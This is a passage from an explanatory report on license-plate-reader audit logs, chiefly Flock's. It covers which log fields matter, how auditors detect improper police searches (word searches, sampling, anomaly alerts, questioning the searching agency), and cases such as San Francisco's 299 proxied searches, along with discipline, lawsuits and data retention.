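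Washington's new law leaves little room for the argument, because an agency must obtain the vendor's logs and keep them, whether or not anyone has looked at them. The law exempts plate reads from public-records requests but not the audit trail, according to MRSC's *Closing the Blinds* (2026), a legal analysis by a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments. AWC (2026), which represents the state's cities, reads the law the same way. Agencies must partly redact anything in the log that identifies a particular car, though the law doesn't specify how much to redact. Redacting two characters of a plate would hide little if the log entry also gave the car's make and color.

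Elsewhere, requesters depend on the state's general records law and on how the agency applies it. Flock's guide, quoted by Have I Been Flocked?, suggests that customers consider redacting plates, reasons and case numbers, negotiating a shorter period and charging a fee in advance.

Released logs have exposed conduct that a police department had little reason to look for. Jason Hunyar, a resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, requested access logs and found that Flock employees had been viewing the city's cameras, including one in a children's gymnastics room. Flock confirmed this and said the employees were giving sales demonstrations, according to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*.

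Releasing a log can also harm the people police looked up. An unredacted row can link a plate to "homicide" or "drug trafficking" even if the driver is a witness, a victim or someone police soon ruled out. The EFF had unredacted logs and chose not to publish them for this reason.

Even an agency that means to protect these people can fail. Alameda, California, published its police department's annual plate-reader audit with black boxes over the officers' names and search details, but left the text underneath. Anyone could copy it into another document, as The Morning Bun's *Auditing access to "cloud-based" automated license plate readers is hard* (2026) reported after the city fixed the file. The audit covered only ten searches, so the damage was small. The same mistake in a network log would expose the targets of thousands of other agencies.

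### A minimum log

Washington's law covers most of what a reasonable minimum log would contain. The table adds the fields whose absence caused the problems above, and a field for blocked searches, which Flock does not log.

| Field | Question it answers | Risk it creates | Does Washington require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and agency | Who searched? | Harassment of officers | Yes |
| Date and time | Was the officer on duty? | Reveals work schedules and helps outsiders identify officers | Yes |
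| Plate or description searched | Did the search fit the case, and did anyone repeat it? | Warns suspects; links innocent people to crimes | Yes, with partial redaction in public copies |
| Purpose and offense | Did the rules allow the search? | Free text can contain names and birth dates | Yes |
| Case or call number | Is there a file that supports the search? | Can identify an open case; officers may paste whole reports into it | Yes |
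| Requesting agency | Who wanted the result? | Reveals joint investigations | Not for each search |
| Networks searched, by name | Whose data did the search reach? | Shows suspects where police can look | Camera locations only |
| Number of reads returned | Did the search find the car? | Suggests where a person has been | No |
| Exports and sharing | Who may still have a copy? | Points to where sensitive copies are | Yes |
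| Blocked searches | Did someone first try a forbidden purpose? | Can make an honest mistake look like misconduct | Not expressly |
| Changes to settings | Who opened the network? | Identifies administrators whom hackers could target | Not expressly |

The searching agency and any independent auditor need every field. A network's owner could do routine checks without names and plates if the log replaced each with a code that stayed the same from row to row. The owner could then see, for example, that user A had searched for car B forty times, and ask for the real name and plate only in such cases.

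The public copy needs more care because its codes can reveal officers and plates. Flock used to give each officer a fixed code in the public logs, but Have I Been Flocked worked out who some of the officers were, and Flock removed the codes. Agencies could avoid this by issuing new codes with every release and delaying the release until most of the cases have closed. The software should not calculate a plate's code from the plate alone, because a computer could try all of the roughly 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits in minutes and recover the plate.

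Each row also needs protection against later changes. Usually, the software adds a short code to each row, calculated from the row's contents and the previous row's code. Anyone who altered or removed a row would have to recalculate every later code, and would be caught if the vendor had already published the latest one. With such a log, West Des Moines could have checked whether the missing searches were still in the master record or somebody had deleted them.

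## Auditing the searches

Even when a log is complete and tamper-proof, somebody still has to pick out the forbidden searches from the permitted ones. This can be quick in an agency's own log. In *Monthly Flock audit*, Investigator Peardon (2025) told the police chief of East Palo Alto, California, that the city's officers had run 844 searches that August, all with valid case numbers or reasons.

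Network logs, which record outsiders' searches, are much longer. For *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026), the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, a panel of residents who examine local government, audited plate readers in the county around East Palo Alto. The jurors could read officers' own searches in a spreadsheet, but they had to load outside searches into a database because one agency's log could have 25,000 a month. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), a clearinghouse where local, state and federal agencies exchange information, searched Redwood City's data almost 800,000 times in two weeks of January 2025, according to Redwood City Pulse. That is about 40 searches a minute, day and night, so software probably ran most of them.

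The jurors rated the audits strong at seven agencies, partial at four and weak at two. Another four agencies gave them no audit reports. The jurors defined a strong audit as one that substantiates the agency's compliance with state law and with each main element of its own policy. A strong rating is little evidence that the audit would catch a search run on behalf of another agency, which the jurors consider inherently difficult to detect.

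An auditor can search the log for suspicious words, draw a random sample, use software to look for unusual patterns, or ask the searching agency what a search was for.

### Searching for words

A word search checks every stated reason against a list of terms such as "immigration" or "ICE". It can cover millions of rows in seconds, but it finds only officers who wrote down a forbidden purpose. Journalists used it to find most of the immigration searches that became public in 2025.

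Some words in the reason field are ambiguous. The San Mateo jurors point out that "warrant" could mean one signed by a California judge or an administrative warrant from ICE. They found no accepted way of filling in the field, even within a single agency. A careless search for "ice" will also return every reason that contains the word "police".

The larger problem is searches that a word list can't find. When the jurors analyzed all the 2025 network searches of one local agency's data, 13.1 percent gave only "Investigation" as the reason, close to the 14.5 percent in the nationwide set of 11.4 million searches. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) reported entries such as "LMAO" and "idk".

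Officers also learn from publicity which words to avoid. The ACLU cites text messages, obtained by the news site Unraveled, between local police and federal agents on a task force. One officer wrote that he had lost his access to Flock because somebody might have typed "immigration" under a colleague's account and brought it "undue attention". His colleagues could conclude that they should stop running such searches or just stop typing the word.

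Counting the offense categories that officers now choose from a menu has a different flaw. In California, Flock disables the categories that conflict with the state's limits on helping immigration enforcement. An auditor who counts immigration searches by California agencies this way will therefore find none, even if officers ran searches for that purpose.

Berkeley's police encountered several of these difficulties in July 2025, in their first audit since the city's cameras were fully in service. City of Berkeley (2025) reported that every outside agency in the log had authorized access and that 99.81 percent of outside searches complied with the rules on permitted reasons. Three statewide searches mentioned federal immigration agencies. According to Local News Matters, the California Highway Patrol had entered "ICE" in one, and the other two contained "CBP". At the time, any California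 agency could search Berkeley's data if it had signed a letter promising to follow the state's ban on immigration use. The department turned off statewide lookup and excluded agencies outside the region.

If Berkeley's auditors rejected only the three immigration-related searches, the 99.81 percent figure implies that they reviewed about 1,600 searches. Mountain View's log had roughly 600,000 outside searches in a year, so Berkeley's auditors either reviewed a small part of their log or also rejected searches for reasons unrelated to immigration. The figure means little unless we know which.

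In its audit, the department did not conclude that anyone had broken the law or its policy, reasoning that a suspicious term "does not by itself establish a violation". The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2025) objected that the audit was vague and did not name the agency responsible or say when the department had noticed the searches. The department's reasoning is sound, since ICE also has criminal investigators and "ice" is slang for methamphetamine. But there were only three searches, and the department could have asked the agencies for the case behind each one.

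### San Francisco's 299 searches

In May 2026, during a routine compliance audit, San Francisco police found that NCRIC had searched the city's plate reads on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, which California law forbids. The police counted 299 improper searches over about a year, or 0.005 percent of all searches in that period, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. That implies a total of about six million searches, or some 16,000 a day.

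NCRIC was entitled to search the data, but it had given night-time access to analysts at the Western States Information Network (WSIN), a federally funded group in Sacramento that supplies criminal intelligence to police in the western states and the Pacific islands. According to Mission Local (2026), the analysts searched the data on behalf of agencies outside California without knowing that state law prohibited it. The agencies included the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US Marshals, the Forest Service, and the state police of Idaho and Oregon. The crimes these agencies were investigating ranged from homicide and kidnapping to theft and poaching.

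The police said that the searches had nothing to do with immigration enforcement or reproductive rights, and that neither ICE nor the Department of Homeland Security was among the agencies (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Chief Derrick Lew said more cautiously that nothing in the audit's text indicated either purpose. He also admitted that the department did not know which searches had found a car, so it did not know what information the analysts had passed on (KALW, *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'*, 2026). ICE could also have received the results secondhand. Mission Local notes that the IRS sent ICE addresses for some 47,000 people in 2025.

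The number of improper searches may be higher than 299. The police had a list of the requesting agencies and their reasons, but Flock's log has no column for a requesting agency, so the analysts most likely typed the agency's name into the reason field. If an analyst typed only "homicide", the search would have looked like one of NCRIC's own. The practice may also be older than a year, if the auditors went back only that far.

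Flock treated the audit as a success. Its spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said that authorized users at a California agency had run the searches, that no system failure had caused them, and that the logs had let the police find them. "This is how accountability is designed to work," he wrote. Brian Hofer of the privacy group Secure Justice said he would take the city to court again, because the police would not take the problem seriously until a judge stopped them. Techdirt's *Cops Continue To Prove They Can’t Be Trusted With Surveillance Tech* gave the department some credit for cutting off access but took its explanations as further evidence for the claim in the title.

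Flock is right that nobody could have counted these searches without a log. Once the department had read the log, it quickly ended NCRIC's access, and similar searches stopped after May 12, according to California Insider's *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*.

But the searches had continued for about a year, and each one also went to between 531 and 763 other police agencies. The 299 searches should have left between 159,000 and 228,000 entries in those agencies' logs, yet San Francisco says it was the first to discover the problem. This is strong evidence that hundreds of departments were not reading their network logs, or not in a way that could reveal this kind of search.

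San Francisco's record is also mixed. Outside agencies searched the city's license-plate data 1.6 million times between August 2024 and February 2025, and reporters, not the police, revealed this. According to EFF, at least 19 of the searches were marked as related to ICE.

The city has since decided to audit more often. *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a policy under which the police will review the logs every month, the city's Department of Police Accountability will audit them every year, and each search will require an incident report. Missouri's new standards also call for monthly audits, and Berkeley's Police Accountability Board asks for them in its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026).

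Frequent audits limit how long a breach can last. In January 2024, San Diego police discovered that a wrong setting had opened their cameras to other California agencies. The error had lasted less than three weeks and affected 12,914 searches (City of San Diego, 2025). Mountain View's cameras were open to agencies across the state for more than a year before police there noticed.

### How large a random sample has to be

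A random sample can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to put on a word list. An auditor picks searches at random, looks into each one, and uses the share that broke a rule to estimate the share in the whole log. This works well for common problems. If officers gave only "Investigation" as the reason for 13 percent of searches, a sample of 100 will contain about 13 of them.

Random sampling works badly when improper searches are rare. Suppose San Francisco had drawn 1,000 searches at random from its six million, and its auditors could recognize every improper search they saw. At an improper-search rate of 0.005 percent, the chance that all 1,000 were proper would be 0.99995^1,000, or about 95.1 percent. The auditors would therefore have had only about a 4.9 percent chance of finding even one improper search.

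The table gives the chance for other sample sizes, and for the 0.19 percent of searches that failed Berkeley's test.

| Searches sampled | Chance of at least one improper search at 0.005 percent | Chance at 0.19 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 percent | 17 percent |
| 1,000 | 4.9 percent | 85 percent |
| 10,000 | 39 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 60,000 | 95 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

San Francisco would have needed a sample of about 60,000 to have a 95 percent chance. At one minute per search, reviewing them would take one person 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. One minute is optimistic if the auditor has to find out whether the stated reason was true.

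A clean sample can still miss thousands of improper searches. If an auditor checks 1,000 random searches and finds nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of all searches were improper. A log of six million searches could still include nearly 18,000 improper ones.

Auditors can do much better by dividing the log into groups and sampling each one. The 299 improper searches all came from WSIN's analysts. Suppose those analysts ran 2,000 searches of San Francisco's data in the year, so that about 15 percent were improper. A random sample of 20 of their searches would then have a 96 percent chance of including at least one improper search. The auditors would need to tell the analysts' searches apart from the rest of NCRIC's, for example by time of day, because Flock no longer gives camera owners the user names.

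Sampling each agency separately also prevents a very active one from dominating the sample. If software runs tens of thousands of searches a day for an intelligence center, a simple random sample will consist mostly of those searches. A large number of permitted searches also lowers the overall percentage of prohibited ones. San Francisco's 0.005 percent would be ten times as high if the log had a tenth as many permitted searches, but the harm to the 299 drivers would be the same.

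### Audit Assistance and the officers it caught

Flock did not at first see looking for misuse as its role. Its chief communications officer told the press that "it is not Flock's job to police the police", a remark Senator Wyden quoted in an October 2025 letter. In April 2026 the company released Audit Assistance, which continuously monitors an agency's searches and alerts its administrators to patterns that differ from the agency's typical use. In the announcement, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (Police Magazine, 2026), Flock conceded that auditing had traditionally been "manual, tedious, and reactive".

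The tool looks for behavior such as repeated searches for a single plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Flock won't disclose the full criteria because it says that would help officers avoid detection. About a third of its 7,000 police agencies had turned the tool on by August 2026, when Flock announced that the tool would become compulsory by the end of the year.

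Audit Assistance has had some clear successes. In the week of that announcement, the sheriff's office in Bibb County, Georgia, arrested three former deputies accused of using Flock cameras to track people with whom they had personal relationships. The sheriff credited Audit Assistance with uncovering the misuse (Kantra, 2026, *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*).

This kind of detection is well suited to stalking, because a stalker tends to search for the same plate repeatedly. The Reynoldsburg officer's 40 searches for a former partner would be easy to spot, whatever reason he gave for them. Two officers there resigned in August 2026 during the investigation, according to Axios. But an officer who looks up a woman once, as a favor to a relative, may leave no unusual pattern.

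On-behalf searches can be even harder to detect, because the tool compares an agency's current use with its past use. If a police department runs searches for ICE every week, those searches are part of its typical use. WSIN's analysts had worked at night for about a year, so their night searches may have come to look routine for NCRIC. Any alert would also have gone to the administrators at NCRIC, which had given the analysts access.

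An officer is especially hard to catch if he administers the system himself, as some police chiefs do. The Inquirer reports that some chiefs have been fired or charged over misuse. Langley hopes that mayors and city managers will press for regular audits or supervision by outside police. Flock has also proposed to lock out officers whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has reviewed the searches. Kantra describes the lockout as part of the August package, while the Inquirer reported that Flock was still considering it.

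How often the tool works is unknown. The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers accused or convicted of spying on people with plate readers, and confirmed more than a dozen further cases after publishing that count. According to Lartey, the offenders were frequently men spying on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Langley told the Inquirer that these cases showed the logs were working, because Flock "actually found cops that abused their power". Flock reports that agencies identified more misuse after it introduced the tool.

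The ACLU replied that arrests do not show how well the tool works, because nobody knows how many officers misuse the system. Flock's auditing could be catching 95 percent of violators or 5 percent. If 60 known offenders were 95 percent of the total, about three would have gone undetected, but if they were 5 percent, about 1,140 would have.

An increase in detected misuse has the same weakness, because it could mean that the tool works, that officers are misusing the system more, or that supervisors are looking more carefully because of the publicity. A case is evidence for the tool only if an alert, rather than a complaint from the victim, brought it to light. According to the sheriff, alerts revealed the misuse that led to the three Bibb County arrests, but we can't calculate a detection rate from three arrests in one county.

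The ACLU wants an independent evaluation. In a simple one, officers would run staged improper searches without telling the administrators, and the evaluator would count how many the tool flags. Flock could keep its criteria secret from the public during the test. The test would also need to measure false alarms. If the tool flagged 1 percent of searches, a department that runs a dozen a day would get an alert about every eight days, which a sergeant could easily handle. At the same rate, San Francisco's network log would produce 60,000 alerts a year.

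### Asking the agency that searched

The first three methods find searches that look suspicious. To learn what a search was for, an auditor usually has to ask the agency that ran it, and the answer can completely change the auditor's assessment of it.

EFF found a search by police in Davidson, North Carolina, with the reason "Employment Background". Screening a job applicant is not a criminal investigation, so this looked like clear misuse. The chief called the entry a "poor choice of words by our investigator". He said his department did not use plate readers for employment checks, but a background check had turned up a possible violation of a protective order. If so, the search was legitimate. EFF also listed police in Mississippi, Texas and Illinois who had entered similar reasons, and the Davidson explanation may not apply to them.

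San Francisco's audit also depended on asking. The log attributed the searches to NCRIC, and the police learned only through further investigation that WSIN's analysts had run them. Asking works particularly well against this kind of mistake, because an analyst who doesn't know a search is illegal has no reason to lie about it. A phone call in the first month might well have ended the practice.

It works less well against an officer who is hiding something, because he can repeat the false reason he gave in the log, and the auditor can't check it without the case file. The San Mateo jurors note that a case number is useful for audits within one department but not across departments, because California's police have no common case system. The camera owner therefore needs a right to see the file, or at least to have someone independent look at it.

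Few sharing arrangements seem to provide for audits, but Menlo Park, California, is moving in that direction. Its police found in June 2026 that NCRIC had improperly searched their data too, according to The Almanac. They revoked all their sharing agreements in July and now require outside agencies to sign new ones and commit to periodic audits to regain access.

With such a commitment, a city could pick 100 outside searches at random each month and require the searching agency to produce the case behind each. If 1 percent of searches were improper, the city would have a 63 percent chance of drawing at least one in a month, and would almost certainly draw one within a year. Officers who knew that any search might be checked would also have a reason not to run improper ones. At San Francisco's rate, though, the program would have only about a 6 percent chance of drawing an improper search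 in a year.

### Estimating what the audits missed

Auditors can sometimes estimate how many violations an audit missed by comparing it with a second audit of the same log. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the fish in a later catch are marked.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a police department audits a year of searches and finds 200 improper ones. An outside team audits the same log separately and finds 150, of which 60 are also on the department's list. The outside team has therefore found 60 of the department's 200, or 30 percent. If it found 30 percent of all the improper searches, then its 150 are 30 percent of the total, and the total is about 500:

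200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

The two audits together found 290 different searches (200 + 150 − 60), so neither audit found about 210 of the estimated 500. With an overlap of 60, chance alone could make that estimate wrong by about 80 in either direction. Matching the two lists is easy, because every search in Flock's logs has its own ID.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an improper search more likely to be on the other. This is false if both audits rely on the reason field. Suppose the log contains 2,000 improper searches. In 500 of them the officer typed something revealing, such as "ICE", and in the other 1,500 he typed "investigation". Two teams with somewhat different word lists could find 200 and 150 of the revealing entries, with 60 in common, and they would again estimate a total of 500, which is only a quarter of the improper searches. More word searches would not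 correct the error, because none of them could find any of the 1,500.

The estimate can also be too high. If the department looks mainly for immigration searches and the outside team mainly for stalking, their lists will hardly overlap. With only three searches in common, the same formula gives a total of 10,000.

San Francisco and Menlo Park both found improper searches by NCRIC. Each search went to hundreds of agencies, so many of the same searches were probably in both cities' logs. The two audits may not have been independent, because Menlo Park's came a month later and may have followed San Francisco's lead, and both cities' auditors may have relied on what the analysts had typed.

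A useful second audit would start from evidence outside the log. For searches run on behalf of another agency, the best source is probably the agency that asked. If WSIN kept its own record of requests from outside California, an auditor could check what share of the resulting searches the first audit had included in San Francisco's 299. For ICE, an auditor could match the emails in which its agents ask local detectives to run a plate with the log, by plate and time. This method would still miss phone requests that neither side wrote down.

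## Acting on a breach and on copies already taken

A network's owner can shut out an agency within minutes of finding a forbidden search. Punishing the person who ran it can take months, and a lawsuit can take years, and neither erases what the searcher learned.

### Cutting off access

San Francisco's police chief, Derrick Lew, turned off the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center's access to the city's plate reads after his department found the 299 improper searches, and similar searches stopped. This protected only his own city's cameras. Each search had also covered more than 500 other agencies, which had to cut off the center themselves or trust it to control its analysts. The access setting applies to a whole agency, so the center's staff who had not broken the rule lost access too.

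The vendor can cut off access to every network at once. After the Illinois secretary of state's demand, Flock paused its pilots with Customs and Border Protection and other federal agencies across the country, which also protected towns in states that had never complained. This did more against direct federal searches than any town could, but the company made the decision itself and could later reverse it. The pause also didn't stop local police from searching on behalf of federal agents, and an immigration agent turned away by one department can call another.

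A department that doesn't yet know who got in, or how, can close its network first and investigate afterward. Renton's deputy police chief, Ryan Rutledge, told NPR that his city had temporarily locked out all outside agencies while it checked its settings (Kaste, 2025, *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data*). Neighboring police lose some useful searches in the meantime, but that seems justified to stop searches that nobody can explain.

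### Discipline and prosecution

The Palos Heights police department disciplined the detective who shared his Flock password with a federal officer, changed its passwords, and gave more security training. The local chief had no power over the federal officer, who had run the searches. Unraveled reported that the officer was a Drug Enforcement Administration agent and that he apologized to the detective in a group chat. Flock began requiring a second login step in August 2026, about 19 months after those searches.

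A San Jose case shows that firing an officer can punish misuse but can't take back a location already shared. Police Chief Paul Joseph says an off-duty officer used a personal device to find the car of a woman who had accused the officer's relative of domestic violence, according to KQED's *It's Not Illegal for California Police to Misuse Flock Data*. Putman (2026), in *Calif. officer fired for giving ALPR location data to domestic violence suspect*, reported that the officer sent the location to the relative, a cousin, who then tracked her down. The department fired the officer.

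Prosecutors did not charge him, at least in part because California's law on unauthorized searches doesn't cover plate-reader data. The city's vice mayor, Pam Foley, told KQED that there should be more ways to hold such an officer accountable "than just firing him". She and Mayor Matt Mahan want the legislature to add criminal penalties. KQED's headline is accurate only about criminal law, because the state's plate-reader law lets people sue someone who knowingly caused them harm. The woman seems to have a strong claim, but she would have to bring it herself, against a relative of the man she had accused.

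Firing or charging officers probably deters those who stalk better than it deters those who help ICE. Police chiefs don't want their officers tracking former wives. But a Texas sheriff who approves of helping ICE will not discipline a deputy for doing so, and the Illinois village whose cameras the deputy searched has no power to discipline the deputy.

### Ending the contract or keeping it

Evanston, a Chicago suburb, switched off all 19 of its cameras and sent Flock a notice ending the contract on September 26, 2025. According to Illinois Times, the city cited the state audit and Flock's admission that it had no separate permissions for federal users. Flock is contesting the decision as a breach of contract. If the company is right, Evanston could owe money for cameras it no longer uses.

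Oak Park, another Chicago suburb, acted on less evidence. On August 5, 2025, before the state announced its finding about federal access, the village's trustees voted to cancel a contract they had renewed a year earlier. They worried that immigration agents might be able to reach the data, which would violate the village's sanctuary ordinance. Two trustees proposed switching off the eight cameras for 90 days instead, while the police finished an audit. The village president said she wished the board had chosen that, though she thought it would probably still have canceled the contract.

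Springfield, the state capital, kept its 83 cameras, which cost $207,000 a year, or about $2,500 each. Police Chief Joe Behl told Illinois Times that the readers had produced "great results in closing cases" and that the city does not share its data with federal agencies. That policy covers direct sharing but not searches by other police on ICE's behalf. Mount Prospect's police did not know about the 262 immigration searches of their cameras until the state told them. Ed Yohnka of the ACLU of Illinois said that when a city shares data, its privacy policy is only as good as "the weakest link" among the recipients.

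Ending a contract is the surest way to prevent future breaches because the cameras stop recording, but it protects residents only within the town. All but one of Oak Park's cameras stood within two blocks of the Chicago line, and residents who drive into the city or the next suburb pass cameras that the village doesn't control. Changing vendors may not help either, since federal agents also had access to Forest Park's data through a Motorola system.

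San Francisco kept its Flock cameras and tightened the rules for using them. Under the new policy, police lose access to plate reads after 30 days and must connect each search to an incident number, according to KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions*. Mayor Daniel Lurie credits the cameras with reducing crime, although crime can fall for other reasons. A privacy advocate called the changes "performative" in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's 'Performative'* (Sturm, 2026), which points out that similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches.

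The advocate has a point about incident numbers. The analysts behind the 299 searches were working on homicides, thefts and other crimes, so they could probably have supplied a case number each time. The searches were improper because of who would receive the results. The monthly log reviews in the same policy are more relevant, because they could have ended the practice after weeks instead of a year.

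The city's contract comes up for renewal in February 2027, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*. The city will then have another chance to negotiate stricter terms, and a city has more leverage at renewal than Evanston had when it tried to leave early.

### Warnings from the attorney general

In 2023, seven years after California's plate-reader law took effect, civil-liberties groups found that 71 police agencies were breaking it, according to The Markup. Attorney General Rob Bonta issued his guidance later that year. In 2025 he wrote to 20 departments whose systems were still open to police outside the state. Bonta told Kaste that most of them seemed surprised and that 19 changed their settings.

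That is an impressive result for a letter, but these departments had mostly broken the law by accident and had little reason to resist. The figure also covers only what they did with their settings, not the data outside police had already copied.

The exception was El Cajon, a city near San Diego, whose officials believe the law lets them share license-plate data with police in other states. Bonta's office wrote to the city in August 2024, held a call with its attorney in June 2025 and wrote again that August, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Petition*. Police Chief Jeremiah Larson told KPBS (2025) in August that state lawyers "must not feel strongly" about the violation, or they would already have acted. Bonta sued the city on October 3.

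The case depends on the meaning of "public agency", which the law defines as "the state, any city, county, or city and county" and their subdivisions. El Cajon's reading presumably relies on the word "any", which could include Phoenix. Escondido's city attorney, in the same county, made a similar argument in 2022, but the city later changed its practice, according to inewsource (2025).

Bonta's reading is probably the better one. He points out that the same law requires every public agency that plans to use plate readers to hold a public meeting first, which California can't require of Phoenix. Legislators also changed the definition in 2015, replacing "every state agency" with wording about "the state". He also cites a 2025 bill supporting his interpretation, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed, but this argument is weaker because the bill shows little about what legislators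 meant in 2015.

Bonta also told Kaste that he suspects out-of-state police of searching El Cajon's data on behalf of federal agents, because some gave reasons such as "ICE assist" for their searches. City manager Graham Mitchell says El Cajon does not share data with federal agencies, and the city agrees that the law forbids it.

The court had scheduled a hearing for February 2026, but the case was still unresolved in late October (Coffey, 2026, *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta*). In January, more than 100 outside agencies could still search the city's data, and its cameras had detected more than 682,000 vehicles in the previous 30 days. If traffic was steady, the cameras made about 11.6 million detections in the 17 months between Bonta's first letter and his brief.

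### Suits by residents

In February 2026, an Oakland law firm filed a class action against Flock on behalf of California drivers. The suit alleges that Flock let out-of-state agencies search San Francisco's data more than 1.6 million times in seven months, and that outsiders searched the data of the small Silicon Valley city of Los Altos more than a million times. Flock replied that it takes privacy and legal compliance "extremely seriously", according to Fox 10 Phoenix. Responding to other Bay Area critics that month, the company said it was confident its protections comply with state law.

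The number of searches is the best-supported part of the complaint, because reporters had already found 1.6 million outside searches of the city's data between August 2024 and February 2025. The drivers still have to show that Flock, and not just the police who used its settings, is responsible for the sharing. They probably also have to show harm. In July 2026 a state appeals court found that a plate-reader company's collection of data is not harm in itself, according to California Courts Newsroom's *San Diego appeals court finds that license plate data collection alone* (2026). That does not necessarily defeat a suit about illegal sharing, but most drivers will find it hard to prove that someone outside California looked at their plate reads.

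Two nonprofit groups that serve San Jose residents, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the ACLU of Northern California, took a different approach. They argued that the city violates the state constitution by letting police search stored reads without a warrant. Menconi (2026), in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*, reported that Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed the suit in October, following an appellate decision that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets.

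Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, write that EFF will appeal. They say the judge ignored US Supreme Court rulings on how much a person's combined location records reveal. The disagreement is over whether many sightings differ in kind from one. A bystander can see a car go by but can't see where it went every day for a month. San Jose faces a separate federal suit over its cameras.

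| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| California v. El Cajon, October 2025 | The city illegally shares data outside the state | Nothing final by late October 2026 |
| Class action against Flock, February 2026 | Flock let outsiders search California data | No ruling reported |
| Nonprofits v. San Jose | Police need a warrant to search stored reads | Dismissed in October 2026; EFF plans to appeal |
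| ACLU v. San Diego, September 2026 | The city should stop using plate readers and delete the data | No ruling reported |

### Why nobody can recall the copies

If the Illinois village finds the Texas deputy's search a month later, it can block the sheriff's office, cancel its contract and complain to the attorney general. The deputy may lose his job. But the immigration agent will still know where the car was that evening, and if he used the information to find the driver's home, he no longer needs the plate read.

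In its case against El Cajon, the California attorney general's office acknowledged to the court that once an out-of-state agency has the data, "California has no control over how that data is shared." The office asked for orders to stop the city from sharing, but not for orders to make sheriffs in Florida or Tennessee delete what they had saved. A California judge would have little power to enforce a deletion order against them.

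The ACLU's suit against San Diego asks a court to make the city remove its cameras and delete everything they have collected, according to PANA's *ACLU sues city of San Diego and SDPD* (2026), a local news report reposted by a San Diego community group. Deletion would prevent any later search of the city's archive, but police elsewhere would keep the results they had already saved.

A city could require recipients to delete its data on request as a condition of access, but it would need to know which records to list. San Francisco's police couldn't say which of the 299 searches had found a car, so they couldn't send Idaho a list of records to delete. They also couldn't check whether Idaho had complied. If a read had become evidence in a criminal case, police might be legally required to keep it.

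Software can make copying much faster. An automated system like the one that probably ran the bulk searches of Redwood City's data could save every result, and the recipient would then still have those copies however quickly the city deleted its own.

### Keeping reads for less time

Nobody can recall a copy, so the safest approach is to keep less data. A retention period is the only one of these controls that doesn't depend on the searcher's honesty or cooperation, because even an officer with a stolen password can't find a read that the software has deleted.

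The table uses El Cajon's traffic to estimate how many reads a city would hold under different rules. It counts each of the 682,000 vehicles detected in 30 days as one read and assumes steady traffic.

| Retention period | Reads stored at any time | What a detective can do |
|---|---|---|
| One year, the upper limit at some California agencies | About 8.3 million | Check where a newly identified suspect's car was last spring |
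| 30 days, Flock's old default | 682,000 | Investigate most crimes reported within a few weeks |
| Seven days, the new default | About 159,000 | Investigate crimes reported promptly |
| Three minutes, in Wyoming's bill | About 47 | Receive alerts, but not search the past |

Police want longer retention periods because some crimes come to light late and some investigations move slowly. A detective who takes three weeks to identify a burglary suspect will still want to know whether the suspect's car was near the house. In 2025, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 274, which would have set a 60-day limit and added random audits. Police groups said the bill could hinder investigations (CalMatters, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, a decision the attorney general's brief attributes to the budget.

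The same brief cites a 2020 state audit of Los Angeles, which found that 99.9 percent of the 320 million stored images showed vehicles that weren't on a hot list when they were photographed. This is good evidence that almost all the images are of people police had no reason to look for. Police say they keep the images because some may become useful later, and the audit's figure does not measure how often that happens.

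Flock's own figure is more relevant. Langley says that over 90 percent of searches without a full plate happen within a week, which suggests that a seven-day limit would hinder detectives fairly little when they have only a description such as "gray pickup". But the figure excludes searches for a complete plate, which detectives run after identifying a suspect. It also counts searches rather than solved cases, so the remaining searches, under 10 percent, might include many of the hardest investigations or mostly routine checks that led nowhere.

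Most cities will not move to seven-day retention automatically, because existing customers keep the period they had approved. Missouri's new standards cap retention at 30 days for reads not tied to an active investigation, according to Lartey, and San Francisco chose the same limit when it tightened its policy. EFF notes that Flock has sometimes charged customers for longer retention, so the price may keep some towns at seven days. It also asks what would stop the company from reversing its changes later.

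### The Evidence Mode exception

Flock has responded to the police case for longer storage with Evidence Mode, which lets detectives preserve particular reads for an active investigation. Langley says customers who adopt the seven-day period get it free. It should work well when police learn of a crime within the week and the investigation takes longer, but it can't help with a crime first reported on day 12, because the software has already deleted the reads.

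The ACLU worries that the feature may keep every read a search covers. At El Cajon's volume, saving one day's reads from the whole city would preserve about 22,700 records, nearly all of them about people with no connection to the crime. If detectives did that for 30 cases on 30 different days, they would rebuild the month-long archive that the seven-day limit was meant to eliminate. A city can prevent this by allowing police to save only the reads that match a suspect's car and by setting a deletion date for each case. It should also include saved reads in its audits, since otherwise an officer could preserve records of a former partner's movements by attaching them to any open investigation.

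### What a three-minute limit would stop

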